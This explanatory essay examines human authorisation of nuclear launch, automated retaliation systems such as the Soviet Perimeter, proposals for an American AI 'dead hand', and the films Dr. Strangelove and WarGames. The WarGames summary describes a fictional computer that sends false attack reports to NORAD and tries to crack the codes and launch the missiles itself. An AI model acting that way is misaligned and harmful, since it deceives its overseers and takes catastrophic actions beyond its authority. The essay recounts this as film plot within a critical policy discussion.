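# Human authorisation of nuclear launch and autonomous weapons, and what Dr. Strangelove and WarGames show about automated launch

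## How a nuclear launch is decided, and where a person can stand in the process

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, sensors, procedures and communications through which a state orders or withholds the use of its nuclear weapons. Computers have been part of these systems since the 1950s, and capable artificial intelligence (AI) has made the old question of which tasks a machine may do alone more pressing. A common answer is that a person must authorise the gravest military decisions, above all a nuclear launch, at least until the reliability of AI is well understood. Many people give the same answer for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

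Much of the imagery in this debate comes from two films. In Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a rogue American general sends bombers against the Soviet Union, which has secretly built a doomsday machine that responds automatically to a nuclear attack and can't be switched off. In John Badham's *WarGames* (1983), the American military gives a computer control of its missile silos after human crews balk at launching in a test, and a teenager who breaks into the computer to play a game nearly starts a real war.

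### The American launch sequence

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the written rule to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper that reserved the decision to the president. The Defense Department reaffirmed the rule in a 2024 report to Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, but the Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

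A missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take half that. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out the American response to a Russian attack minute by minute. Bruce Blair was a missile launch officer before he studied nuclear command, and he opposed the posture he described. His figures are informed estimates, not an official timetable.

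Within a minute of the Russian launch, an infrared satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust. The data go at once to warning teams, including those at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attack, and Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces. By minute four, the teams must report how confident they are that a nuclear missile threatens North America. If their confidence is medium or high, officers alert the president and try to get senior advisers onto a conference call, which takes until about minute nine. The head of Strategic Command then has roughly one minute to describe the threat, present the possible responses and the number of civilians each would likely kill, and recommend a response.

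Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, between minutes ten and fifteen. American warning practice draws on two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so that a fault in one kind of sensor is not easily mistaken for an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the official term, "dual phenomenology". On Blair's timings, however, the president hears the options before the radars have confirmed anything, and the radar report arrives while he is deliberating.

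The president has until about minute seventeen to decide. A military aide carries the "football", a satchel of prepared war plans, and the president tells the Pentagon war room which one to use. An officer there asks him to prove his identity, and he replies with a code from a card called the "biscuit". By minute twenty the war room has sent the order directly to the silo, submarine and bomber crews. The message, about half the length of a tweet, contains the chosen plan, the time to begin, the codes that unlock the weapons, and an authentication code that the crews compare with one in their own safes. By minute twenty-two the silo crews have aimed and unlocked the missiles and sent the launch signals. The missiles leave over the next five minutes, and the first Russian warheads land at about minute twenty-seven.

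Estimates of how long crews take to launch agree fairly well. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes*, an explainer archived in January 2017, gives 60 seconds for land-based missiles and 12 minutes for submarines once the order arrives. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018) gives a little more than a minute for silo crews and says submarines would fire about 15 minutes after the president gives the order.

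Estimates of the president's share of the half-hour vary. Blair's timeline allows seven minutes, while his 2018 article gives six or less, after a briefing that officers may compress to 30 seconds. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts put it under ten minutes. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, leaves two or three minutes at best, once officers have ruled out a false alarm (a report of an attack that is not happening) and set aside enough time to get the missiles out of the ground. A warhead from a nearby submarine could arrive in 15 minutes, too soon for the full sequence, which takes 22 minutes before the first American missile launches.

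The president also cannot count on having advisers on the call. Blair reports that in exercises and real incidents, word often failed to reach key advisers in time, and that sometimes none of them joined, leaving the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an incoming attack but before any warhead has landed. Lewis calls this "launch under attack", while Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, uses that phrase only for firing after the first detonations.

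Missile silos are in known places and cannot move, and the command posts that would order retaliation are also vulnerable. An enemy who believed that a surprise attack could destroy both might be tempted to try it. Supporters of the option to launch before incoming warheads land argue that it removes this temptation. According to the Congressional Research Service, they add that a president need not use the option and can wait for better information, and that in today's conditions a president would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out Russian attack.

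Critics reply that the president's choice is less free than it looks. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who described a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack." Officers call this pressure "jamming" the president. Blair wrote in 2018 that nuclear exercises still featured it, although President Obama had told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning. If the warning is false, this pressure could lead the president to start a nuclear war by mistake, and warning systems falsely reported attacks during the Cold War.

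In Blair's timeline, American submarines begin firing at minute thirty-five or later, after Russian warheads have started to land, so the deadline comes from the silos and command posts. As Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that American forces could absorb a first strike and still retaliate. She also describes a proposal to "decide under attack", in which the president would order retaliation at once but set a later time for carrying it out. She expects the military to resist it because it raises problems for deterrence and for reassuring allies. Washington does not disclose which course it would take, and Hays regards the ambiguity as deliberate, because an attacker who cannot predict the response has less reason to risk a surprise attack.

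### Always and never

Command systems have to satisfy two demands. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the American version as an "always/never" requirement. Forces must always be able to carry out the president's launch order, whatever the damage around them, and a weapon must never launch or detonate by accident or without the president's authority.

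The two demands conflict, since each check against an unauthorised launch adds something that can fail when a real order comes. Most familiar safeguards serve the "never" side. Under the two-person rule, two authorised operators must each confirm and act. Split knowledge divides critical information so that no operator can complete an arming or launch procedure alone. Coded locks called permissive action links, in use since the 1960s, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Hays notes that their designers meant them to slow things down. They protect different weapons at different stages. According to the defence journal War on the Rocks, warheads for silo and submarine missiles are unlocked before they go onto the missile, so the final safeguard there is the unlock codes in the launch order.

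The rule that two people must act together in a launch capsule does not bind the president, who alone decides whether to order a launch. Under one proposal that Blair considered among the stronger reforms, the defense secretary would confirm that an order for first use came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that the order was legal.

Several arrangements serve the "always" side by keeping a launch possible if the leadership is killed or cannot be reached. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in advance to military commanders, though Washington rolled this back at the end of the Cold War. Hays describes a similar arrangement that still exists, in which classified procedures allow a senior officer aboard an airborne command post to direct nuclear operations if the ground command posts fail. Both arrangements pass the decision to another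 person, whereas the Soviet Union went some way towards passing it to a machine with a system called Perimeter.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for a person's place in such a system are "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorises the specific action. A Minuteman missile, for example, stays in its silo until a crew receives a valid order and sends the launch signal. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on American warships, in its automatic mode, finds and fires at incoming missiles while a sailor stands by to halt it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts with no person able to authorise or stop it in time, as a sea mine does when a passing ship sets it off.

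A nuclear force with a human on the loop would launch unless somebody intervened, so the silence of a person who was dead, asleep or cut off would count as consent. People who discuss the subject do not always distinguish "on the loop" from "in the loop". TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) summarised a panel of Air Force and Space Force officers as insisting that humans stay "in or at least on the loop", although the officers it quoted said only "in".

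Saying that a person is "in the loop" also leaves unclear which steps involve them. A launch involves dozens of acts, and software can inform people of what the sensors have detected, recommend responses by drawing them up or ranking them, or execute an action. Machines already execute much of a launch after a person gives the order. The silo missiles, for example, leave in a pre-programmed sequence. Giving a machine the authority to launch would mean letting it act without such an order.

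Informing is the oldest of these jobs. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) explains that missile-warning systems use rule-based software to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for validation. It also describes Pathfinder, a NORAD system that combines previously separate data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Other tools predict when equipment will break down. Planners have historically preferred software whose reasoning they can inspect and that always gives the same output for the same input. A large language model (an AI system trained on very large amounts of text that answers and reasons in words) does not fit that description well.

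Commanders would like more help with recommending options. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2024 that if a president asked for a plan, he would like to offer options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. In the same talk, which TWZ quotes, he mentioned the computer from *WarGames* and promised that his headquarters would never have one. Another general on the 2025 panel wanted AI to choose the fastest and safest route for a message from the president to the forces. This would give AI a modest role in execution, after the decision had been made, but a routing error could still stop a valid order from arriving.

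How far this has gone is partly secret. Dumbacher, who worked on nuclear policy in government, writes that most current American upgrades replace analogue equipment with digital and do not necessarily add machine learning. The likely exceptions, she writes, are planning, early warning and the merging of intelligence. No state is publicly known to have given an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons, and most nuclear-armed states have pledged in some form to keep the decision in human hands. But the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, reviewed in July 2026, found no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations.

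The best argument for more automation is that it could extend the few minutes a president has to decide. If software could establish sooner, and with more certainty, whether an attack was real, more people could confer for longer before anyone had to choose. Hays thinks a well-designed system might achieve this. On this view, software that informs the decision strengthens human authorisation. But a person who sees only what the software has assembled, and chooses only from the options it has drawn up, may be deciding very little. Dumbacher sees inaccurate information entering the system as the main danger of AI in this area, and she notes that good data for training a warning model is hard to find.

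### Two forms of the claim

Speakers on the 2025 panel demanded human authorisation in two forms, one conditional and one unconditional. Major General Ty Neuman argued that a human had to be in the loop because AI is only as good as the data it receives, and if the data were corrupted, nobody could tell whether the output was sound. That argument supports requiring a person only until the machine's reliability is understood, so better testing could in principle remove the need. Colonel Ryan Rose, also on the panel, thought that testing, validation and oversight could reduce the risks. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara set no such condition. He said that a human, the president, would always make the decision.

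Gebara's version needs a different justification, because even a machine that passed every test would not satisfy it. The justification is that someone must answer for the use of lethal force, and a machine cannot. Cortino and Murphy supply it when they describe the premise of "human in the loop" as being that humans are the morally responsible decision-makers on the use of such force.

Those who would require human authorisation "until" there is enough understanding must say what counts as understanding and who decides when it has been reached. Requiring it "always" means keeping a person in place even if a machine were shown to make fewer mistakes, and so accepting a higher risk of accidental war. Nor is it clear that a person is a reliable safeguard, since a president may have slept badly and have six minutes to decide, with officers pressing for an answer. Knight-Boyle recounts that Bill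 Clinton reportedly lost his authorisation codes for months, and that the FBI recovered Ronald Reagan's from a hospital bin after the attempt on his life in 1981.

One argument for keeping a person in the process is that a person can decline to act even when every checklist points to launch. A machine could also be built to hold back, but only in circumstances its designers anticipated or its training covered. Under the American arrangement, a president who doubts the warning can let the deadline for launching pass. If the attack is real, the country may lose its silo-based missiles, but firing them would not have stopped the incoming warheads, and the submarines would still be at sea.

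## Automatic retaliation: the doomsday machine in Dr. Strangelove and the Soviet Perimeter system

A president's freedom to let the deadline pass is a safeguard against false warnings, but it also gives an enemy reason to hope that nobody will retaliate against a real attack. The strongest case for taking human choice out of a nuclear launch is that a machine could remove that hope and so make an attack less likely.

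### Why a suicidal threat is hard to believe

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening an attacker with unbearable punishment, but the attacker has to believe the threat. Between two well-armed nuclear states, it may not. If a country had just lost its missile silos and several cities, retaliation would not bring them back and would invite the attacker to destroy its remaining cities. A leader who considered only what could still be saved might not retaliate, and an attacker who foresaw this might risk striking first. Threats made on behalf of an ally are even harder to believe. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, doubted that the United States would trade New York for Paris.

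In the 1960s the economist Thomas Schelling explained how a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) applies this reasoning to nuclear launch. Leaders can already limit their own choices, for example by making a threat in public, handing launch authority to junior commanders or keeping missiles on high alert, but a person must still choose to fire. A computer that launches on its own comes closer to throwing away the wheel, because it doesn't take the harm of a nuclear war into account unless it is programmed to.

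Schelling also described a kind of threat that can work without being certain. He imagined two mountaineers roped together. If one threatens to jump, the other won't believe it, because both would die. But the first climber can step closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the other may then give way. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". The idea weakens the case for automatic retaliation, because a modest chance of retaliation may be enough to deter an attack. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 units by crippling its rival unpunished and lose 100 if the rival hit back. Attacking makes sense only if the attacker puts the chance of retaliation below about 9%. A leader who might well retaliate could therefore deter this attacker about as effectively as a machine that certainly would. A machine adds the most deterrence when the attacker expects to kill everyone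 with the authority to respond.

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, took the idea of certain retaliation to its extreme. He imagined spending $10 billion on a device that could destroy all human life. Its owners would bury it deep underground and connect it to a computer, with hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set the device off. Kahn considered coding errors an important technical problem, but otherwise the device seemed the ideal deterrent against a direct attack, because any Soviet leader who ordered one would kill his own population along with everyone else. Air Force Magazine reprinted this passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014).

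Kahn then considered extending the threat to lesser provocations. The United States would publish a list of forbidden acts, like a criminal code for the Soviet Union, and the computer would blow up the world if the Soviets violated any of them. He expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine and publish their own code. The first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side from having a doomsday machine.

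Kahn described the device in order to reject it. Even if it deterred well, deterrence could still fail, and a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically." Giving the trigger to human leaders would not make the device acceptable, because he doubted that any Western government would spend billions to give a few individuals such power over the world. He had once worried that some colonel would draft a formal requirement for the machine, but everyone he asked thought it unacceptable. He was more troubled by a milder version he called the Homicide Pact Machine, in which any failure of deterrence automatically leads two countries to destroy each other. Kahn thought this version was dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

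### The machine in Dr. Strangelove

Kubrick based *Dr. Strangelove* on *Red Alert*, a serious 1958 thriller by the British writer Peter George in which the world narrowly avoids nuclear war. He turned it into a satire that ends in nuclear war, and gave the Soviet Union a version of Kahn's doomsday machine.

General Jack D. Ripper, who commands an American bomber base, believes that communists are poisoning Americans with fluoridated water, and he orders his bombers to attack the Soviet Union. He uses "Plan R", which lets a lower commander order retaliation if an attack has cut off the leadership in Washington. The bombers' radios now accept only messages that begin with a secret code, and Ripper shoots himself without revealing it. A British officer at the base works out the code from Ripper's doodles. The surviving bombers turn back, except one whose radio a Soviet missile has wrecked.

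In Dr. Strangelove, the Soviet ambassador tells the American president that the doomsday machine will go off if a single bomb falls or if anyone tries to disarm it. According to Slate, the machine would set off some 50 hydrogen bombs jacketed in cobalt, and their fallout would make the Earth uninhabitable for 93 years. The physicist Leo Szilard had already explained how such a weapon could work. The ambassador says the Soviets built the machine partly because they feared a "doomsday gap" after reading in the New York Times that the Americans were working on a similar machine. This is much like the race Kahn had predicted.

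Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, makes the case for committing to automatic retaliation. He explains that deterrence means putting "the fear to attack" into the enemy's mind, and that the machine is completely convincing because it rules out human meddling. But he then realises that it could not deter anyone because the Soviets had kept it secret, planning to announce it the following Monday. The last bomber reaches a target and drops its bomb, and the machine destroys the world.

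An advocate of automation can fairly point out that the first failure in the film is human. Ripper orders an attack by abusing an arrangement meant to keep retaliation from depending on a few people in Washington. The machine works as its builders intended. Keeping it secret was also a human mistake, although a man as deluded as Ripper might have attacked even if he had known about it.

In Dr. Strangelove, the doomsday machine turns one bomb into the end of humanity. The president has telephoned the Soviet premier to explain that the attack is unauthorised, and has helped him to shoot the bombers down. A person in charge of the Soviet response could have accepted the loss and chosen not to retaliate. Better sensors would have made no difference, because the machine correctly detects a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, but its builders gave it no way to take account of why the bomb was dropped.

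### How Perimeter worked

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles, fired 40 minutes apart, in what looked like an ordinary test. According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), the Soviets were exercising Perimeter, an automatic retaliation system. Such a system, also called a dead hand, launches or passes on launch authority when it detects an attack and the leadership is silent. Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated Perimeter, and American officials corroborated key details.

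Someone has to turn Perimeter on. In a crisis, the general staff, the highest Soviet (now Russian) military body, sends part of the codes that unlock the missiles to a radio station. According to Blair, the station is in a bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. The general staff normally holds these codes back so that lower ranks can't launch by themselves. Once the station has them, it can act without further contact from the general staff.

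Instruments then monitor for nuclear explosions. Schwartz and Horowitz list radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors, while Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, lists seismic, light and pressure data. If the instruments indicate a nuclear strike, the system checks whether it still has contact with the leadership, according to Nicholas Thompson, a journalist who investigated Perimeter for Wired, in an interview carried by KPBS (2009). The system shuts itself off if the leadership answers, but otherwise launch authority bypasses the usual chain of command and goes to a junior official in a bunker.

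The last step gets the order to the missiles after an attack has wrecked ordinary communications. The station transmits the order through a buried low-frequency antenna to command rockets up to 600 miles away. These rockets launch themselves and fly for about 30 minutes over the missile fields, broadcasting the signal to fire. According to Blair, the nuclear missiles, including those on trucks, then fire without any action by their crews. In the 1984 exercise, a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed the order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a test area in Kamchatka.

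### What remains disputed about Perimeter

Few people now doubt that Perimeter exists. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces described it in 2011 as being on "combat duty", and that a former commander said in 2018 that it had "even been improved". The story took years to win acceptance. In 1993 The Independent reported Blair's account as a claim, although one by a highly respected expert. According to Thompson, nobody had told George Shultz about the system, even though he was the American secretary of state when it came into service. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action* recounts that James Woolsey, a former CIA director, responded to Thompson's description by saying, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

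The system's location and readiness are less certain. Beudot writes that it entered service in 1985 beneath the Ural Mountains, far from the bunker near Moscow that Blair described. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia kept it on combat alert at all times, whereas Thompson understood in 2009 that it was in place but not switched on.

The accounts' most important disagreement is over how much the people in the bunker decide. Blair wrote that a small team had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. Thompson described an official who acquires the ability to order a launch, which suggests that he could also choose not to. Beudot puts three duty officers in the bunker.

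Public accounts don't establish whether Perimeter's officers are free to refuse to launch or merely carry out a procedure. If they can refuse, Perimeter keeps a human in the loop, but that person is junior, cut off from all superiors, and reading instruments that indicate the country has just suffered a nuclear attack. If they merely carry out a procedure, the last real human decision comes when the general staff turns the system on, before anyone knows whether an attack will happen.

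Perimeter's purpose is also uncertain because the Soviets kept it secret, as they do with the doomsday machine in the film. *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost*, published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in 2009, takes its title from Strangelove's complaint about that secrecy. In the KPBS interview, Thompson said the Soviets were so secretive that they didn't even tell their own arms negotiators, and that an enemy who knew about the system could try to disable or trick it. His most interesting explanation was that the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders rather than American ones. A leader with ten minutes to respond to an attack on the radar may launch because he fears losing the chance. If he knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies, he can wait to find out whether the radar has picked up missiles or a flock of geese.

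Thompson concluded that Perimeter had probably made the world safer. This is a serious argument for a dead hand, even one that frightens nobody, but it depends on the system waiting for actual explosions and on Soviet leaders trusting it enough to hold their fire. His interviewer found the explanation odd, because the United States had publicised its Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield, as a deterrent.

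### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two deterrence specialists, called for an American equivalent in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were shrinking the time available to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order. They cited stealthy cruise missiles that radar struggles to track, and quoted an engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. If a president may not have time to respond, an enemy might conclude that a surprise attack could succeed.

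They considered other options and found drawbacks in each. The United States could help its forces survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways, but it would have to accept enormous casualties and perhaps the loss of its leaders. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, though they admitted that this ran against American values. It could station missiles close to its rivals to push them into arms control, but if a rival refused, the result could be an arms race. Their remaining option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces to carry it out. They acknowledged that this went further than Perimeter, because the system would select the response from its own assessment of the attack. They also conceded that AI often fails, and that engineers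 cannot train it on repeated nuclear wars as they train a program on games of Go.

Lowther and McGiffin's proposal drew mostly critical attention. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) summarised it as giving artificial intelligence control over the launch button. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019), Lowther replied that he and McGiffin had chosen a provocative title for a more nuanced argument.

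*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks five years after the pair's original article, gave a fuller design. A newly elected president would work through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the warning and remind the president of the response he had chosen for the nearest matching scenario. In automatic mode, which the president could switch on during a crisis after notifying the enemy, it would match the incoming strike to a scenario and authorise the response itself. Several algorithms of different designs would have to produce the same result at each step, and if they didn't, the system would bring in a person.

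Their best point is that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and would face the decision for the first time with only minutes to make it. A choice made calmly in advance, with advisers present, might well be better than one made half asleep. But manual mode would provide most of this benefit, and it would let the president notice if the real situation didn't resemble the one he had planned for.

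*Whither Skynet* (O'Brien, 2019) disputed the premise that warning time is collapsing. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile, but it is slower over a long flight, so leaders would have more time. The nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo could destroy a port but could not reach Strategic Command, which is inland in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines have threatened Washington with little notice for decades. American missile submarines are always at sea and would survive to retaliate.

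He also doubted that a machine could cope with the information available in a crisis. A Go program has complete information about the board, but in a war the enemy would feed false data to American sensors, and fighting might knock out sensors and communications before anyone used a nuclear weapon. He granted that people would struggle with this too, but he saw no sign that a computer would do better. Running several algorithms offers limited protection, because algorithms that work from the same corrupted data can all reach the same wrong answer.

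O'Brien did want AI to sort intelligence. He gave the example of a Soviet ship that American analysts had photographed at a nuclear storage site and again unloading in Cuba in 1962. They connected the pictures only after the missile crisis. For the problem of a dead or unreachable president, he preferred cheaper remedies, such as mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, or a "letter of last resort". In Britain, the prime minister writes these letters, which contain sealed instructions for submarine commanders to open if the government has been destroyed. They serve much the same purpose as a dead hand but leave the launch to a person.

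The American proposal also differs from Perimeter in when it would retaliate, which matters more than its use of AI. Perimeter waits until nuclear weapons have exploded and the leadership has gone silent. In automatic mode, the American system would respond to weapons still in flight, which makes it an automated form of launch on warning. A convincing false alarm could set it off. It would also lack the advantage Thompson saw in Perimeter, because it would act before anyone could find out whether the warning was true.

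### Whether automated threats persuade anyone

Lowther and McGiffin assume that an enemy would find an automatic response more convincing. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with British voters and members of parliament (MPs). In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. Respondents first read an ambiguous warning from Vladimir Putin telling NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. In one version of the threat, Russian officials would carry out the order under Putin's control. In the other, a computer would launch automatically on detecting the NATO attack. Members of the public saw one version, and MPs saw both in random order.

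Making the threat explicit had an effect in all three surveys. In the first, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%. Automating the threat had less consistent effects:

| Effect of the automated threat, compared with the human-controlled one | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060 people) | MPs, October 2024 (117 people) |
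|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seemed more likely if NATO crossed the line | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No significant difference (0.6 points) |
| Respondents were less willing to cross the line | Yes | No significant difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Accidental nuclear use seemed more likely | Yes, by more than 13 points | Yes | No significant difference (1.6 points) |

Differences in wording explain some of the variation. In the first survey, the automated version included an explicit statement that a computer would take the final decision instead of Putin. The researchers removed that sentence from the later surveys to make the test harder.

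The MPs matter most, because they are closest to the people who would decide. Their answers fit poorly with the theory that automation works by making a threat more believable. MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at almost the same level under human control (38.5%) and automation (39.1%), yet they were somewhat less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have expected voters to forgive them more easily for backing down from a machine. Their later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), calls automated threats more credible without separating the MPs from the public, a stronger claim than the MPs' answers support.

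The surveys also removed doubt about whether the Russian system was on by telling respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed it. In a real crisis, the target might suspect a bluff or a hidden off switch, and it is hard to prove to an enemy that no such switch exists. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building these systems. They worry that a state might build one to protect a conquest, whereas the Soviets built theirs to answer an attack.

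### When a dead hand would pay

Even if automation does deter, it can also launch when it shouldn't. A simple calculation, with invented figures, shows how good the machine would have to be. Suppose a country faces a 0.10% chance of deliberate nuclear attack each year, and a dead hand would halve that to 0.05%. Let *f* be the yearly chance of false triggering, meaning that the system launches although no enemy government has ordered an attack. Suppose also that a real attack and a false launch would be equally disastrous, each costing *L*. The expected yearly losses are:

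- without the dead hand, 0.10% × *L*
- with it, (0.05% + *f*) × *L*

The dead hand reduces the expected loss only if *f* is below 0.05%, or less than one false launch in 2,000 years on average. The threshold is this low because the chance of attack was small to begin with, so even halving it leaves very little room for false launches.

The result depends on the assumptions, and changing some of them favours automation. If Thompson is right, a dead hand also makes leaders themselves less likely to launch on a false warning. If it cut that yearly risk from 0.04% to 0.01%, the reduction of 0.03 percentage points would raise the limit on *f* to 0.08%.

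Other changes would lower the limit. If a false launch would be twice as harmful as a real attack, the limit falls from 0.05% to 0.025%. That could happen if the machine launched the whole arsenal in response to one stray bomb. If the rival responds by building its own dead hand, as Kahn expected, two machines could fail, and each machine's risk of a false launch would have to stay below 0.025% unless the second also makes an attack less likely.

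Nobody has a reliable figure for *f*. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch by Perimeter was impossible to know but clearly higher in a crisis, when its operators would turn it on. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* describes reported faults in Russia's wider command system. At times the central system became unable to send commands, and a few silos or regiments reported that they were in "combat mode". The main system could still prevent an accidental launch, and Russian officials denied that their controls were weakening. But one of the conditions Perimeter checks for is a lack of communication from commanders, which an equipment fault might cause as well as an attack.

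Requiring both explosions and silence makes a false launch much less likely, provided that the two don't have a common cause. If each had a 1% chance of arising falsely during a crisis, and they were independent, both would arise together in only one in 10,000 crises. But a single accidental or unauthorised detonation near Moscow could produce both, by killing the leaders or cutting their communications. Perimeter's instruments would then correctly detect both the explosion and the silence, and the officers in the bunker would be the last chance to avoid a war, if they are free to refuse.

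## False attack warnings, WarGames, and the people who doubted the screens

*WarGames* (1983) opens in an American missile bunker, where two officers receive an order to launch. The captain wants to talk to someone before he kills millions of people, and he won't turn his key even when his younger colleague points a pistol at him. The order turns out to be a drill. So many crews fail it that John McKittrick, an engineer at NORAD, gets permission to take the crews out of the silos and put a computer called WOPR in charge of the missiles. WOPR constantly simulates nuclear war and learns from the results.

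David Lightman, a teenage hacker in Seattle, is looking for unreleased games when his modem connects to WOPR. He guesses a password that its designer, Stephen Falken, left in the system, and chooses a game called Global Thermonuclear War. NORAD's screens show the simulated Soviet attack as a real one. Lightman hangs up, but WOPR keeps playing to win and sends NORAD false reports of bombers and submarines. Lightman finds Falken and brings him to NORAD just as hundreds of missiles appear on the screens. Falken persuades the general in charge to wait until the first warheads should have landed. Three bases that should have been destroyed report no damage, and the general prepares to call off the counterattack. WOPR then tries to guess the codes and launch the US missiles itself, with nobody in the silos to refuse. Falken and Lightman stop it by making it play tic-tac-toe against itself until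 it learns that some games have no winner.

McKittrick's worry is reasonable, because an enemy may doubt that the missiles would be launched if crews won't obey a valid order. But once WOPR is in charge, it controls what appears on the screens at NORAD, and the officers' only independent evidence comes from the bases, after the incoming missiles should have hit. In the real American false alarms, officers had independent evidence within minutes, and it was the main reason they doubted the screens.

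The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* credits one of those alarms with inspiring *WarGames*. This is possible, but the film's writers began in 1979 with a story about a dying scientist and added the military computer later. They did visit NORAD, and they based the film's general on its commander, James Hartinger.

### The test data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, the displays at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a huge Soviet missile attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the error in a memo to President Jimmy Carter, which the White House aide William Odom forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Data from a test scenario had entered the live warning system, which automatically sent the alert to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was simulated. Their display showed more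 than 200 missiles coming from submarines alone, and the National Security Archive gives a total of 1,400.

Some sensors also sent their data directly to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Officers there noticed anomalies within a minute. The satellites were working normally but had detected no launches, and the radars showed nothing coming from the sea. An emergency conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation says NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way.

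By then ten fighters had taken off. The aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war had also taken off, without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also reacted. Brown told Carter that none had gone on higher alert. IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, adds that bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown's account deserves more weight because he wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to military reports. But he also wanted to reassure the president, and he suggested points for answering Congress, the press and allies.

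Researchers have questioned whether the best-known story about 9 November happened that day. In a 1996 memoir, Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate, and was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Odom did handle other false alarms at night, including one at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, when a radar in Oregon picked up a falling rocket body that looked like a submarine missile. *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022) recounts that he told Brzezinski he had wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

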